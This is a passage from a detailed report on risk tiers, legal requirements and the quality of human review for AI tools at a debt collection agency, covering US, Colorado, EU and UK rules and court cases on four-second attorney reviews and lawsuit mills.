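According to the National Law Review, John McNamara, a former CFPB official who now works for a collections software firm, sees risk growing as AI moves from analysing information to dealing directly with consumers. He considers account scoring, payment-plan tools and back-office monitoring less risky than chatbots, outbound voice bots and software that prompts collectors during calls. He is most cautious about outbound voice bots, partly because calls with an artificial voice can lead to lawsuits under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act.

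His order is a sensible first guess when an agency knows only whether a tool talks to consumers. A voice agent's mistake reaches the consumer within a second, while a collector has a chance to stop a bad payment plan. The grid partly supports his order, because a function that acts never gets a lighter review than one that informs at the same level of consequence.

His order fails for call summaries. Summarising a call is analysis, and the consumer never reads the summary, but an error in it can lead to the same breach as a chatbot that ignores a dispute. McNamara fears that a model will miss a disguised refusal to pay in a live chat, but it can miss one just as easily in a transcript. In the chat, the consumer can see that the answer makes no sense and repeat the refusal. Choosing whom to sue is also analysis, and it can lead to a deduction from someone's wages.

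A call summary influences credit decisions and how a firm treats a consumer, because the next collector relies on it. Regulators and lawyers often assume that summarising is separate from these decisions. An article in the National Law Review on the state bank supervisors' new framework contrasts an employee who uses AI to summarise documents with a system that influences credit decisions or the treatment of consumers. An earlier NAIC draft sorted AI systems into supportive, augmented and automated, and counted only models that augment or automate decisions about consumers as having direct consumer impact. An insurer that called its summary tool supportive could have left it out of that count.

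### What the published schemes measure

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the organisation of US state financial regulators, released an AI Supervisory Framework in September 2026. It is a discretionary tool for examiners and includes an optional AI Use Case Risk-Tiering Worksheet. According to Mondaq's *State Financial Regulators Release AI Supervisory Framework*, a firm using the worksheet first records the AI use, its business purpose and its role. The firm then assesses consumer impact, human oversight, the potential harm from errors or an outage, and data sensitivity, and may rate the use as low, moderate or high risk. The worksheet suggests controls for each tier, ranging from a written acceptable-use policy to independent model validation by a qualified party.

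The CSBS worksheet fits collections better than most schemes because it rates a single use and includes the effect on the consumer. It also includes data sensitivity, which Larkfield's six questions cover only indirectly, through what an error would expose. But Mondaq's list has no separate factor for how many accounts one fault can reach or whether anyone would notice it. Reversibility appears elsewhere in the framework, among the points that examiners consider for systems that act with little human direction. Those points would not cover a call summary, which is not such a system.

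Human oversight is a more awkward factor. If more oversight lowers a tool's rating, a firm could rate its call summaries as low risk because collectors read them, then tell collectors they can stop reading them because the tool is low risk. A collections agency that uses the worksheet can avoid this by scoring the use with and without the review, and choosing controls based on the score without it. According to The Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026), the framework also contains sample uses with risk profiles, which an agency can compare with its own ratings.

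The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework of February 2026 works at the level of the whole firm. The US Treasury released it after work with more than 100 financial institutions and two industry bodies. Mushahwar and Rippe (2026) describe how it works in a law firm's client alert, *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. A firm fills in a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, and its answers determine what it is expected to do under the framework. A matrix sets out 230 control objectives covering governance, data, model development, validation, monitoring, vendors and consumer protection. A reference guide of more than 400 pages gives examples of evidence for them.

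An adoption stage describes the firm, so a manager can't use it to decide whether call summaries need closer checking than queue scores. An agency at an early stage could still be using one very dangerous tool. The framework is more useful once the manager has chosen a check. Mushahwar and Rippe expect examiners to ask who owns each control, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. For the call-summary check, Larkfield could answer that the collector owns it, that the software won't save a note until she has answered the questions, and that the log keeps both versions.

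The third scheme, *The Human/AI Collections Matrix* from the vendor Abstrakt, rates 13 types of conversation from 1 to 5 for complexity, compliance risk, empathy and judgement. It assigns balance inquiries, due-date reminders and standard questions to AI, and complaints, uncertain identity, legal threats, bankruptcies, deaths and vulnerable consumers to people. AI and collectors should share the work on payment plans, while collectors should handle disputes and hardship with AI assistance. Abstrakt calls the ratings its own operating framework and tells companies to adapt them.

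Abstrakt gives no formula for choosing an owner from the ratings, and the total score doesn't determine the choice. Hardship totals 18 points and goes to a collector with AI assistance, while uncertain identity totals 16 and goes to a person alone. However, the five types that go to a person alone are exactly those that score 5 for both compliance risk and judgement. A dispute scores 5 for compliance risk but 4 for judgement, one point short of that group.

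The matrix covers only conversations, so it leaves out queue scores, call summaries and lawsuit selection. It also doesn't rate reversibility, scale or notice. It gives a balance inquiry a 2 for compliance risk, which seems low when the most common complaint to the CFPB alleges that the consumer doesn't owe the debt. A manager must also know the type of call to apply the matrix, but a balance inquiry becomes a dispute as soon as the consumer says the figure is wrong. Abstrakt partly addresses this by proposing that firms measure the share of calls needing a person that the AI passed to one.

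Certavixx Technologies proposes the scheme closest to Larkfield's in a letter published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The company wants firms to set controls by delegated authority, potential harm, reversibility, connectivity and speed of propagation. It imagines one model that drafts research summaries, recommends credit decisions and makes payments, and argues that each use needs different controls even though the technology is the same. Speed of propagation matters in collections too, since a bad software update could spoil 2,000 call notes on its first day.

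### Do the ratings give false precision?

A sceptical collections manager could call the table guesswork. Larkfield's thresholds of 10 and 100 consumers could as easily be 20 and 200, and a determined manager could make a case for putting almost any tool in the middle column. The same criticism applies to banks. *Model risk tiering*, a journal article on how financial firms rank their models by risk, found that the calibration of their tools is "largely judgmental" and often depends on whether the firm had already assigned its models to tiers.

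More numbers don't solve the problem. A Lehigh University tool uses six ten-point scales, which allow a million combinations, but sorts the results into five bands. The Australian government grid rates both an almost certain but insignificant harm and a rare but severe one as medium. For Larkfield, the first might be a slightly awkward greeting on every call and the second a lawsuit against the wrong person, and the two should not get the same review.

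A grid can commit the agency in advance to a level of review. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) defines risk tiers as categories of expected harm that specify beforehand which mitigations and responses will follow. Without such a commitment, a manager tends to decide how much checking a tool needs when the backlog is worst. Vague wording weakens the commitment, so each rating should rest on a fact that two people can check. "Can this output affect what we report to a credit bureau?" is therefore a better question than "Could this cause serious harm?", which is open to argument.

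Descriptions in words help for the same reason. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes the mildest security lapses as ones that staff quickly identify and correct without real harm. The agency also asks for a written rationale of at most 200 words for each risk rating. At Larkfield, the compliance officer and the manager who wants the tool could each rate it alone and then compare reasons. If they disagree, the higher rating should stand until they resolve it, because too low a rating leaves consumers unprotected, which is worse than wasting some reviewing time.

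Many debt collection functions involve a legal rule or a consumer in difficulty, so letting the worst answer set the rating can put nearly all of them at high. An agency that rates everything as high has set no priorities, and its reviewers will have so little time for each item that dispute letters get the same ten seconds as reminders. Splitting products into functions prevents some of this, as do fixed limits such as approved wording or a cap on payments. If nearly every function still rates as high, the agency should rewrite its descriptions.

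Low ratings also need checking, because few people will look at a tool again once it is rated low. In California, a generative AI system with a low rating skips the second part of the state's assessment, but the technology department can audit such ratings. Larkfield's compliance officer could pick two low-rated functions each quarter and ask someone outside the team that uses them to rate them again.

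Some ratings will prove wrong. National Law Review's *State Regulators Sharpen Focus on AI Risk Management and Supervision* advises institutions to revisit their assessments as technologies, vendors and operations change, and an incident is an even better reason to do so. Suppose the chatbot takes a $400 payment from a consumer who misread the date of her next payday, and her rent payment bounces. Larkfield had rated chatbot payments as medium because it could refund them, but a refund three days later came too late for her rent. The compliance officer should raise the rating to high that day, which means a collector decides on each payment until the agency has reduced the risk.

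One option is a fixed limit that allows the chatbot to take only instalments the consumer has already agreed with a collector, on the agreed date, and requires it to pass every other payment to a person. If a few months of samples then showed no similar case, the compliance officer could return those instalments to medium review.

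## What do laws and examiners require a person to do?

The *legal minimum* is the human involvement that the law requires whatever the firm's own risk rating. For most of Larkfield's nine uses it is lower than a collections manager might expect. Apart from the work of attorneys, federal debt collection law never tells an agency to have a person check an AI output before it takes effect. The rules that bear on human review do one of three things:

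- *Liability rules* make the agency pay for an error, whoever or whatever made it. The FDCPA is the main one.
- *Review rights* let a consumer ask a person to look again at an automated decision. Colorado has created such a right, and the European Union and the UK have older ones.
- *Governance expectations* ask a firm to show examiners how it controls its AI. They come mostly from state regulators, and few of them are binding.

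An agency that meets one kind of rule can still break another. For example, a careful AI policy can satisfy an examiner, but the agency can still owe damages for a letter that states the wrong balance.

### Liability for the mistake

Most courts treat the FDCPA as a strict liability law, so a consumer can win without showing that the collector intended to break it. If Larkfield's dispute tool puts a wrong balance in a reply, the agency is as liable as if an employee had typed the figure, whether or not anyone reviewed the letter. A review therefore helps the agency only if it stops the error or supports a defence afterwards.

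A consumer who wins can recover any actual loss, additional damages of up to $1,000, and her attorney's fees. The $1,000 limit applies to each lawsuit, however many violations the consumer proves. In a class action, additional damages for the whole class cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is less. Suppose a software fault puts wrong balances in 2,000 letters and Larkfield has a net worth of $3 million. The class could recover at most $30,000 in additional damages, or $15 a letter. If 200 of those consumers sued separately and won, their additional damages could total $200,000, and Larkfield would also owe attorney's fees in each case.

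### The bona fide error defence

A collector is not liable for a violation if it proves that the violation was unintentional, that it resulted from a genuine ("bona fide") error, and that the collector maintained procedures reasonably adapted to avoid that error. Documented review matters for the third requirement.

The defence does not cover misreadings of the FDCPA. In *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010), a law firm had misread the statute and told a homeowner that it would assume her debt was valid unless she disputed it in writing. The US Supreme Court held that the firm could not use the defence for a mistake of law, reasoning that the word "procedures" fits steps for avoiding clerical or factual errors. So if Larkfield's compliance officer misunderstood the rule on disputes and wrote her version into the software, the agency could not use the defence for the resulting letters, and a second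 employee with the same misunderstanding would approve them all.

Asserting that procedures exist is also not enough. In *Reichert v. National Credit Systems* (2008), an agency had tried to collect an unauthorised fee that its client, a landlord, had added to the debt. The agency said it had procedures and that the client had always been accurate before. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected the defence because the agency had not explained what the procedures were or how they would have caught such an error. The statement "a human reviews all AI output" has the same weakness, since it doesn't explain what the review involves or how it would catch errors.

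For the call note that omitted a dispute, Larkfield could offer better evidence: that the software will not save a note until the collector has recorded whether the consumer disputed the debt, that the agency trained her to answer that question, and that rechecks of other calls found her answers accurate. Each of these steps addresses the error that occurred. But the logs could hurt Larkfield. If they show her answering all four questions within two seconds on every call, the consumer's lawyer will argue that the agency had a written procedure but did not follow it in practice.

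Regulation F requires debt collectors, including Larkfield, to keep evidence of both compliance and noncompliance until three years after their last collection activity on the debt. Override logs and failed spot checks probably count as such evidence. Collectors must also keep any call recordings for three years after the call.

Courts have largely not yet decided how to treat a language model's omissions. Litigants will probably argue over errors that the agency already knew about. If a test in March showed that the summary tool often missed disputes from callers with strong accents, and Larkfield changed nothing, it would struggle to defend the same omission in June as a bona fide error. Skipping tests so as not to learn of problems would be a poor choice, because an agency that never looked for errors will find it hard to show that its procedures were adapted to avoid them.

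Under credit reporting law, a human check can be inadequate if it relies only on the disputed record. When a credit bureau passes on a consumer's dispute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the firm that supplied the information to investigate. In *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004), a woman said that she had never been jointly responsible for her former husband's credit card. Employees of the card issuer compared her details only with the company's computer records, which she said were wrong, found that they matched, and confirmed the debt. A federal appeals court upheld a jury's verdict against the issuer because its staff had not looked for underlying documents such as the card application. A Larkfield employee who compares an AI-drafted dispute reply with the account file alone would make the same mistake.

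The FDCPA also protects a collector that follows a CFPB advisory opinion in good faith. But in May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including several opinions on debt collection, so a collector should check that any opinion it relies on is still in force.

### Colorado's right to a human review

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) takes effect on January 1, 2027. It replaced a broader 2024 law and, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), drops that law's mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. Under the new Act, a firm must give notice that it uses software in decisions about consumers. If a decision goes against a consumer, the firm must send an explanation within 30 days, let the consumer correct the data used, and offer "meaningful human review" to the extent commercially reasonable.

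These duties apply only when software *materially influences* a *consequential decision*, meaning one that significantly affects a person's access to an opportunity, or its terms, in a listed field such as financial services. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), the software's output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring, recommending or limiting the options.

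That wording is unclear in a common case. Suppose Larkfield's model proposes $150 a month, and a collector works through the consumer's budget and also arrives at $150. One could argue that the model influenced the outcome, because the collector saw its figure first, or that it did not, because she would have reached the same figure alone.

The Colorado Department of Law, which writes the rules under the Act, asked the public to help choose between two competing tests on this point in its first draft of August 11, 2026, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). The department chose one in a revised draft of October 6. National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) describes the chosen test as closer to California's than the alternative,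 but with a rebuttable presumption, which a firm can overturn with evidence.

California's rules, whose compliance date is also January 1, 2027, cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026), a person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If a collector meets all three conditions, the California rules don't cover the payment-plan tool.

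Having a person review the software's output would probably not exempt it from Colorado's AI law. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) finds no general exception in the Act for outputs that a person reviews. At the rulemaking hearing on October 26, some speakers wanted the test to depend on how far the firm relied on the software and whether a person had judged independently of it. Others defended the presumption. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) adds that commenters asked what evidence would prove that a person had decided independently.

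The department adopted final rules on November 19. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes them as broad. An output may materially influence a decision if the person responsible for the decision reviews the output, if it filters or narrows the information that person considers, or if no person is meaningfully involved. Larkfield should therefore assume that the Act covers its plan proposals, and keep the collector's own budget calculation in case it needs to argue otherwise.

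### How debt collection came within the rules

The August draft defined a financial or lending service as credit, money transfers, bank accounts, check cashing or "installment payment plans", the same list that California uses. The draft did not name debt collection, but a model that proposes installments on an overdue debt fits the last item fairly well, though a collector could argue that the words refer to plans for buying goods.

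One example in the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* came closer to collections. A bank's AI infers from a customer's location, credit score and payment history that she is unlikely to repay her card debt, and the bank sends the account to collections on that basis alone. The bank has not sent her a notice under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, and usually would not need to, because the federal regulation exempts action on an account already in default. The bank must therefore send the Colorado disclosure instead. The sample disclosure states that an automated system was the sole basis for the decision and lists what the inference was based on.

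This example could affect Larkfield even if it had no AI of its own, because its two card issuers might refer accounts this way. Under the August draft, a firm had to suspend the adverse outcome, where possible, while it corrected wrong data or carried out a human review. An issuer might therefore ask Larkfield to stop collecting on an account it placed a month earlier, so Larkfield needs a way to receive such requests and pause the account the same day.

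SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms and banks, asked the department to exclude servicing and collections from the draft definition. But the adopted rules expressly include both, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

### What the Colorado reviewer has to do

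The August draft describes a meaningful review in the most detail. The October draft changed the standards for reviewers, so an agency should follow the adopted text on details, but the August draft shows that the department intended review to involve much more than a second signature.

Suppose a consumer in Denver offers $60 a month, the model proposes $150, and the collector refuses the $60, so the consumer asks for a human review. Under the August draft, Larkfield would have to confirm her request within 10 days and answer it within 45 days of receiving it. Where feasible, the reviewer should not be the person who made the original decision or anyone who reports to that person. If the collector's own team leader had approved the $150, as Larkfield's exception review sometimes requires, a leader from another team would have to take the case.

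The reviewer would need training in the subject and in what the software takes into account. She must have the power to change the outcome, free from steering by senior managers and from retaliation. A bonus that shrinks whenever she accepts a lower instalment would be hard to reconcile with that independence. The draft also barred automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review, so she could not use the model for a second opinion. The Act does not count a tool that only summarises as such technology, but listening to the recording would still be better than reading an AI summary, which may contain the original error.

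The reviewer's task depends on what the consumer says went wrong. If the software seems to have malfunctioned, the review may consist of correcting it and running the decision again. If the software lacked important information, such as a rent increase, the reviewer has to consider the consumer's evidence herself.

The draft's example of a store credit card shows how little a review could involve. A store refuses a shopper a card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked and that her credit score was below the store's threshold. An agency could handle some payment-plan requests in the same way. That would be a mistake if the consumer had explained why the budget on file was out of date, because a model that worked correctly would still produce the same wrong answer from the old budget.

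Another provision of the August draft could matter more to collectors than the human review. It treated a consumer's statement that a piece of personal data is wrong as sufficient proof if the firm did not get the data from her and has no documents to support it. When debts change hands, balances and payment histories often reach the agency without documents. If the software based an adverse decision on such data, the consumer could get the data corrected by saying it was wrong.

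The reviewer would have to give reasons specific to the consumer's evidence rather than a general description of how the model works. Larkfield would also have to record the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the evidence available to her, and why she confirmed or changed the outcome. An agency that already keeps such records for the bona fide error defence would need to record little more.

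### When a firm may refuse a review

A firm can decline a human review that is not commercially reasonable. The August draft listed seven factors for deciding this, including the harm to the consumer, whether the outcome is reversible, the firm's size, the cost of one more review and whether qualified reviewers are available. No single factor is decisive. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the outcome was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. A refused payment plan would rarely qualify for that presumption.

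The firm carries the burden of proof and needs specific evidence. National Law Review confirms that the adopted rules include this requirement. Suppose Larkfield receives 25 requests a month from Colorado and each takes 45 minutes, or about 19 hours a month. An agency with 60 collectors would struggle to argue that it can't afford that. If a consumer group sent Larkfield 5,000 identical requests in one week, it would have a better case, but it would still need figures for its staff and the time each request takes.

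### After the October hearing

The rules are not quite final, and the Colorado attorney general cannot yet enforce the Act. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general still has to issue a formal opinion on the adopted rules, which become final 20 days after publication. The AI company xAI is challenging the Act in federal court and has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the court to block it. Under an order in that case, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on such a request.

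Early enforcement may be light. In its letter with the October draft, the department promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that this statement does not bind the department or define those words. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two consumer groups called for stronger rules.

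For an outside agency such as Larkfield, the harder question is who owes the duties. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) says that the business making the consequential decision keeps the duties of a deployer (the Act's term for a firm that uses the software) even when a third party runs the software. When a bank refers a debt to Larkfield, the bank has plainly made that decision. Responsibility is less clear if the bank caps discounts at 40% and Larkfield's model refuses a consumer any discount. The bank could say that Larkfield chose the terms, and Larkfield could say that it applied the bank's policy. Their contract should state who sends the disclosure and who reviews the case, although it would not necessarily decide who is liable to the consumer.

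The Act also leaves unclear which collection steps count as consequential. Refusing a payment plan probably counts, because it changes the terms on which someone can repay. Moving a call from Monday to Thursday looks more like a routine operational decision, which the Act excludes. A lawsuit clearly has a legal effect, but it may not affect "access to" a financial service or its terms. The definition's mention of debt collection strengthens the argument that a lawsuit does.

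The Act generally exempts hospitals and other organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The exemption may not cover Larkfield's work for its hospital clients, because a collection agency working for a hospital is usually a "business associate" under HIPAA, a separate legal category. Unless the agency's lawyer concludes that the exemption applies, the cautious course is to treat hospital bills and card debts alike.

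### European and British law

A US agency collecting from US consumers will rarely fall under European law, but European courts and regulators have had longer to consider what happens when people follow a score. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

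A firm might try to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by putting an employee between the software and the consumer. The EU Court of Justice made that harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, which would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in the consumer's legal protection, because the bureau would disclaim the decision and the lender could not explain the score.

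The judgment is consistent with the earlier test, which looks at effect. If a European agency bought scores from a bureau and its attorney signed every lawsuit the scores supported, the score might still count as the decision despite the attorney's signature. However, the case concerned a new loan, and it is debatable whether suing over an old debt counts as carrying out a contract.

The UK has since loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Firms may now automate significant decisions in more situations if they tell the person about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and give her access to human intervention. The older restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, including health data, so a note that a consumer is seriously ill can change which rules apply to her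 payment plan. A decision counts as solely automated when no person has meaningful involvement in making it. The SCHUFA judgment came after the UK left the EU, so it does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

A careful human check has different legal effects in different places. In the UK and California, a collector who really examines a payment plan can remove the decision from the rules on automated decisions. In the EU, she can usually do so too, provided she does not rely heavily on the score. In Colorado, the consumer may still be entitled to have a second person review the decision.

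The EU's AI Act separately places extra duties, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, but does not mention debt collection. The list probably covers a model that judges whether a borrower qualifies for a new loan to replace the old one, but not a score that only ranks existing debts for calling, because nobody uses that score to decide whether to lend. The classification depends more on a score's intended use than on its mathematics, so a score built for collections would also move towards the high-risk category if the agency sold it to lenders.

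### What examiners can demand

In most US states, human review of AI comes up more in examinations than in statutes. The CSBS framework is discretionary, and CSBS cannot make law, so an agency does not break any rule merely by having no risk tiers or leaving the worksheet blank.

The guidance that Michigan and Connecticut issued in 2026 is also weaker than a statute. Michigan's administrative procedure law describes state agencies' bulletins and guidelines as merely advisory and bars the agencies from enforcing them as law. Connecticut's defines a guidance document as one that lacks the force of law. A collection agency should also check which department issued a document. Connecticut's Department of Banking licenses consumer collection agencies, while Michigan licenses them through a different department from the one that supervises lenders.

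Ignoring such guidance is still risky. An examiner who finds unread dispute letters cannot cite the agency for departing from the CSBS framework, but can cite it for the false balances in those letters under the FDCPA or state law. If the agency needs a state licence, the regulator can usually demand its records and may act against the licence for legal violations. A consumer's lawyer could also quote published guidance to argue that the agency's procedures were not reasonably adapted to avoid errors.

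Clients often make advice binding by writing it into their contracts. Federal banking regulators hold banks responsible for work they give to outside firms, so a card issuer may require human review in its contract with Larkfield. If the contract says that a person will approve every dispute letter, Larkfield must have a person do so, even though no statute requires it.

### The minimum for each use

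The table shows what US law requires a person to do at Larkfield. "Review on request" refers to the Colorado right to human review after an adverse outcome, to the extent commercially reasonable. The Colorado entries are a reading of rules that no court has yet interpreted. "None" means the law does not require a person to be involved, but the agency is still liable for errors.

| AI use | Federal minimum | Colorado addition from January 1, 2027 |
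|---|---|---|
| Call summaries | None | None while the tool only summarises |
| Queue scores | None | Probably none for call order. Review on request if the score settles who can have a payment plan |
| Compliance monitoring | None | None for consumers. Review on request for a Colorado employee if the flags materially influence her pay or job |
| Live prompts | None | Probably none for wording. Review on request if a prompt materially influences a refusal or worse terms |
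| Dispute replies | None for drafting, but the agency must obtain verification before it resumes collecting | None while the tool only drafts. Possibly review on request if it rules on the dispute |
| Plan and settlement offers | None | Review on request after a refusal or worse terms |
| Inbound chatbot | None | Probably none for balances and payments. Review on request if it refuses a plan |
| Outbound voice agent | None under the FDCPA, though telephone-consent law may prohibit the call | Review on request if it refuses a plan or sets worse terms |
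| Lawsuit selection | An attorney must review the case before signing | Possibly review on request, if choosing to sue counts as a consequential decision |

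## When does a person's check catch errors?

Federal debt collection law already requires one human check at Larkfield, the attorney's review before a lawsuit. Collectors have argued in court since the early 1990s about what that review must involve. The automation in the early cases was only a mass-mailing computer, but the court records give volumes and review times, in one case to the second. They show how human review can deteriorate when there are many accounts and each is worth little.

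### Four seconds on a lawsuit

Philip Jackson worked part-time as general counsel to a collection agency whose computers sent letters to about a million people a year over unpaid magazine subscriptions. The letters carried his name and a copy of his signature, and one of them asked Christ Clomon for $9.42. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court agreed that Jackson had broken the FDCPA because he had not reviewed the individual letters or the recipients' files. The court did not accept his approval of the wording and mailing procedure as a substitute for looking at the person's case.

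Pressler & Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, later automated nearly every step before the attorney signed a lawsuit. A debt buyer sent it a data file with the consumer's name, address, balance and recent payment dates. Software screened out people who were dead or bankrupt, clerks checked the time limit for suing, and a template produced the complaint, the document that starts the case. The attorney saw the draft on one monitor and a summary of the data, with any red flags, on the other. If the two matched and he saw no flags, he typed "GD", short for "good", and the software added his signature.

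In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, Judge McNulty (2014) found that the reviewing attorney had Bock's file open for four seconds. The attorney went through 673 complaints that day and rejected 10. He reviewed 300 to 400 on an average day and as many as 1,000 on some days. McNulty concluded that a "four-second scan" was not reasonable attorney review. He did not object to automation as such, and he accepted that people could disagree about how much review is reasonable.

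More time alone would not have fixed this review, because nobody at the firm had seen Bock's card contract or the agreement that transferred his debt to the buyer. Even with an hour, the attorney would still have been comparing the complaint with the data the software had used to write it. His 10 rejections suggest that he did act on the problems he could see on his screens.

Pressler appealed. Judge Rendell (2016), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler LLP*, sent the case back without ruling on the four-second review, because the Supreme Court had just clarified what injury a person must show to sue in federal court. McNulty (2017), in *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, decided that Bock had shown such an injury and restored the $1,000 judgment. He repeated his test, under which a signed complaint is misleading unless the attorney has drafted or carefully reviewed it and has made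 a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support it. The CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission had backed Bock on appeal. In its summary of their brief, *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, the CFPB calls it deceptive to file a collection lawsuit without meaningful attorney review.

The case shows that a firm can be liable for implying a review that did not take place, even if the debt is real. But it isn't evidence that the quick review missed an error. Pressler pointed out that Bock had never denied owing the money and had settled the original lawsuit with a lawyer representing him.

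The CFPB also took action against the firm in 2016. According to the CFPB, Pressler had filed hundreds of thousands of lawsuits, and its attorneys generally spent less than a few minutes on each case, sometimes less than 30 seconds. Carlton Fields' *CFPB Sanctions Law Firm and Debt Buyer For Failing to Review Account Documentation* adds that the firm had 19 attorneys among more than 300 employees, and that the bureau got the review times from the firm's software.

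### Lawsuits by the hundred thousand

The CFPB alleged the same practice on a similar scale in Georgia. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, P.C.* (2014), the firm filed more than 350,000 collection suits there from 2009 through 2013, with never more than 16 attorneys. One attorney signed about 138,000 suits in two years, or roughly 1,300 a week. Support staff decided which accounts were worth suing on, calculated what the consumer owed and drafted the papers. The firm expected attorneys to spend no more than a minute on each suit, and they checked mainly for grammar and spelling.

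The firm later dropped more than 40,000 of these suits, about one in nine, after serving them on consumers. The CFPB believed the firm often did so because it could not substantiate its claims. This is the closest figure in these cases to an error count, but it is rough. A firm may also drop a suit because the consumer has paid, and in most of the suits the consumer either never appeared or agreed to settle, so no judge tested the claim.

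The case ended with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016). Under the order, the firm and its partners paid a $3.1 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. Firm officials said they wanted to stop the "relentless expense and uncertainty" of litigation, according to American Banker's *Hanna & Associates agrees to end collection lawsuit mill case*.

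Signed evidence has had the same problem. A debt buyer often proves its claim with an affidavit, a sworn written statement in which an employee vouches for the debt. In *Midland Funding v. Brent* (2009), a federal court in Ohio heard that one employee of a company in the Encore group, a large debt buyer, signed 200 to 400 computer-generated affidavits a day. The court ruled that his affidavit in this case was false because he had no personal knowledge of the account.

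In September 2015 the CFPB issued orders against Encore and another large debt buyer, Portfolio Recovery Associates. It found, among other things, that employees had sworn they had reviewed records when they had not. Encore had to refund up to $42 million and pay a $10 million penalty, and Portfolio Recovery had to refund $19 million and pay $8 million. Neither admitted wrongdoing. The bureau later accused both of violating those orders. Encore settled in 2020 with a $15 million penalty, and Portfolio Recovery in 2023 for more than $24 million in refunds and penalties.

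Both buyers were clients of the Hanna firm, according to the CFPB. Two people could therefore sign off on a debt without examining it, first an employee who swore to records he hadn't read and then an attorney who trusted the affidavit. The same can happen at Larkfield if a collector approves a payment plan because a team leader will review it, and the team leader then approves it because the collector did.

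### The law firm that won

Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, an Ohio law firm with its own collection unit, sent 4.2 million demand letters under the heading "Attorneys at Law" between July 2011 and October 2017. The firm did not require an attorney to review each account before the letter went out, and did not claim to. The CFPB sued on much the same theory that had succeeded against Jackson, but lost.

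After a four-day trial in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A.*, Judge Nugent (2018) found that the firm's attorneys were meaningfully involved in collecting the debts. They investigated each client before taking it on and obtained warranties that its debts were valid. They sampled account documents, examined how the client calculated interest, and dealt with time limits and arbitration clauses. They also wrote the letter templates, the staff policies and the criteria that outside vendors used to screen out consumers who should not get a letter.

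An advisory jury found the letter misleading in some way, but did not find that the CFPB had proved the lawyers were uninvolved. Judge Nugent accepted only the second finding. He also rejected the CFPB's survey, in which 40% of people shown the letter believed that a lawyer had reviewed the account, but so did 20% of those shown a version that called the firm a collection service. He found no evidence that the heading had influenced anyone's decision to pay.

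Differences in the facts help reconcile this result with the earlier cases. Jackson's letters carried an individual attorney's signature, while Weltman's carried only the firm's name, did not mention a lawsuit, and did not claim that anyone had reviewed the account. Weltman also required an attorney to review a consumer's account before filing suit, the step at which Pressler failed. Lawyers can therefore be involved enough in a routine letter by writing good rules for it, at least in Nugent's view, but someone must look at the case before a lawsuit is filed. Other judges need not follow his reading. In *Bitzko v WWR* (2019), a federal court in New York examined the same firm's screening process in a separate lawsuit.

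Weltman's attorneys did the same kind of work as Larkfield's compliance officer when she sets fixed limits in the software. Good screening rules can stop every letter to a bankrupt consumer, but they can't detect a payment that the creditor forgot to record. Nobody at the trial counted how many of the 4.2 million letters were wrong, so the firm's victory doesn't show how well its rules worked.

### An employee who clicks

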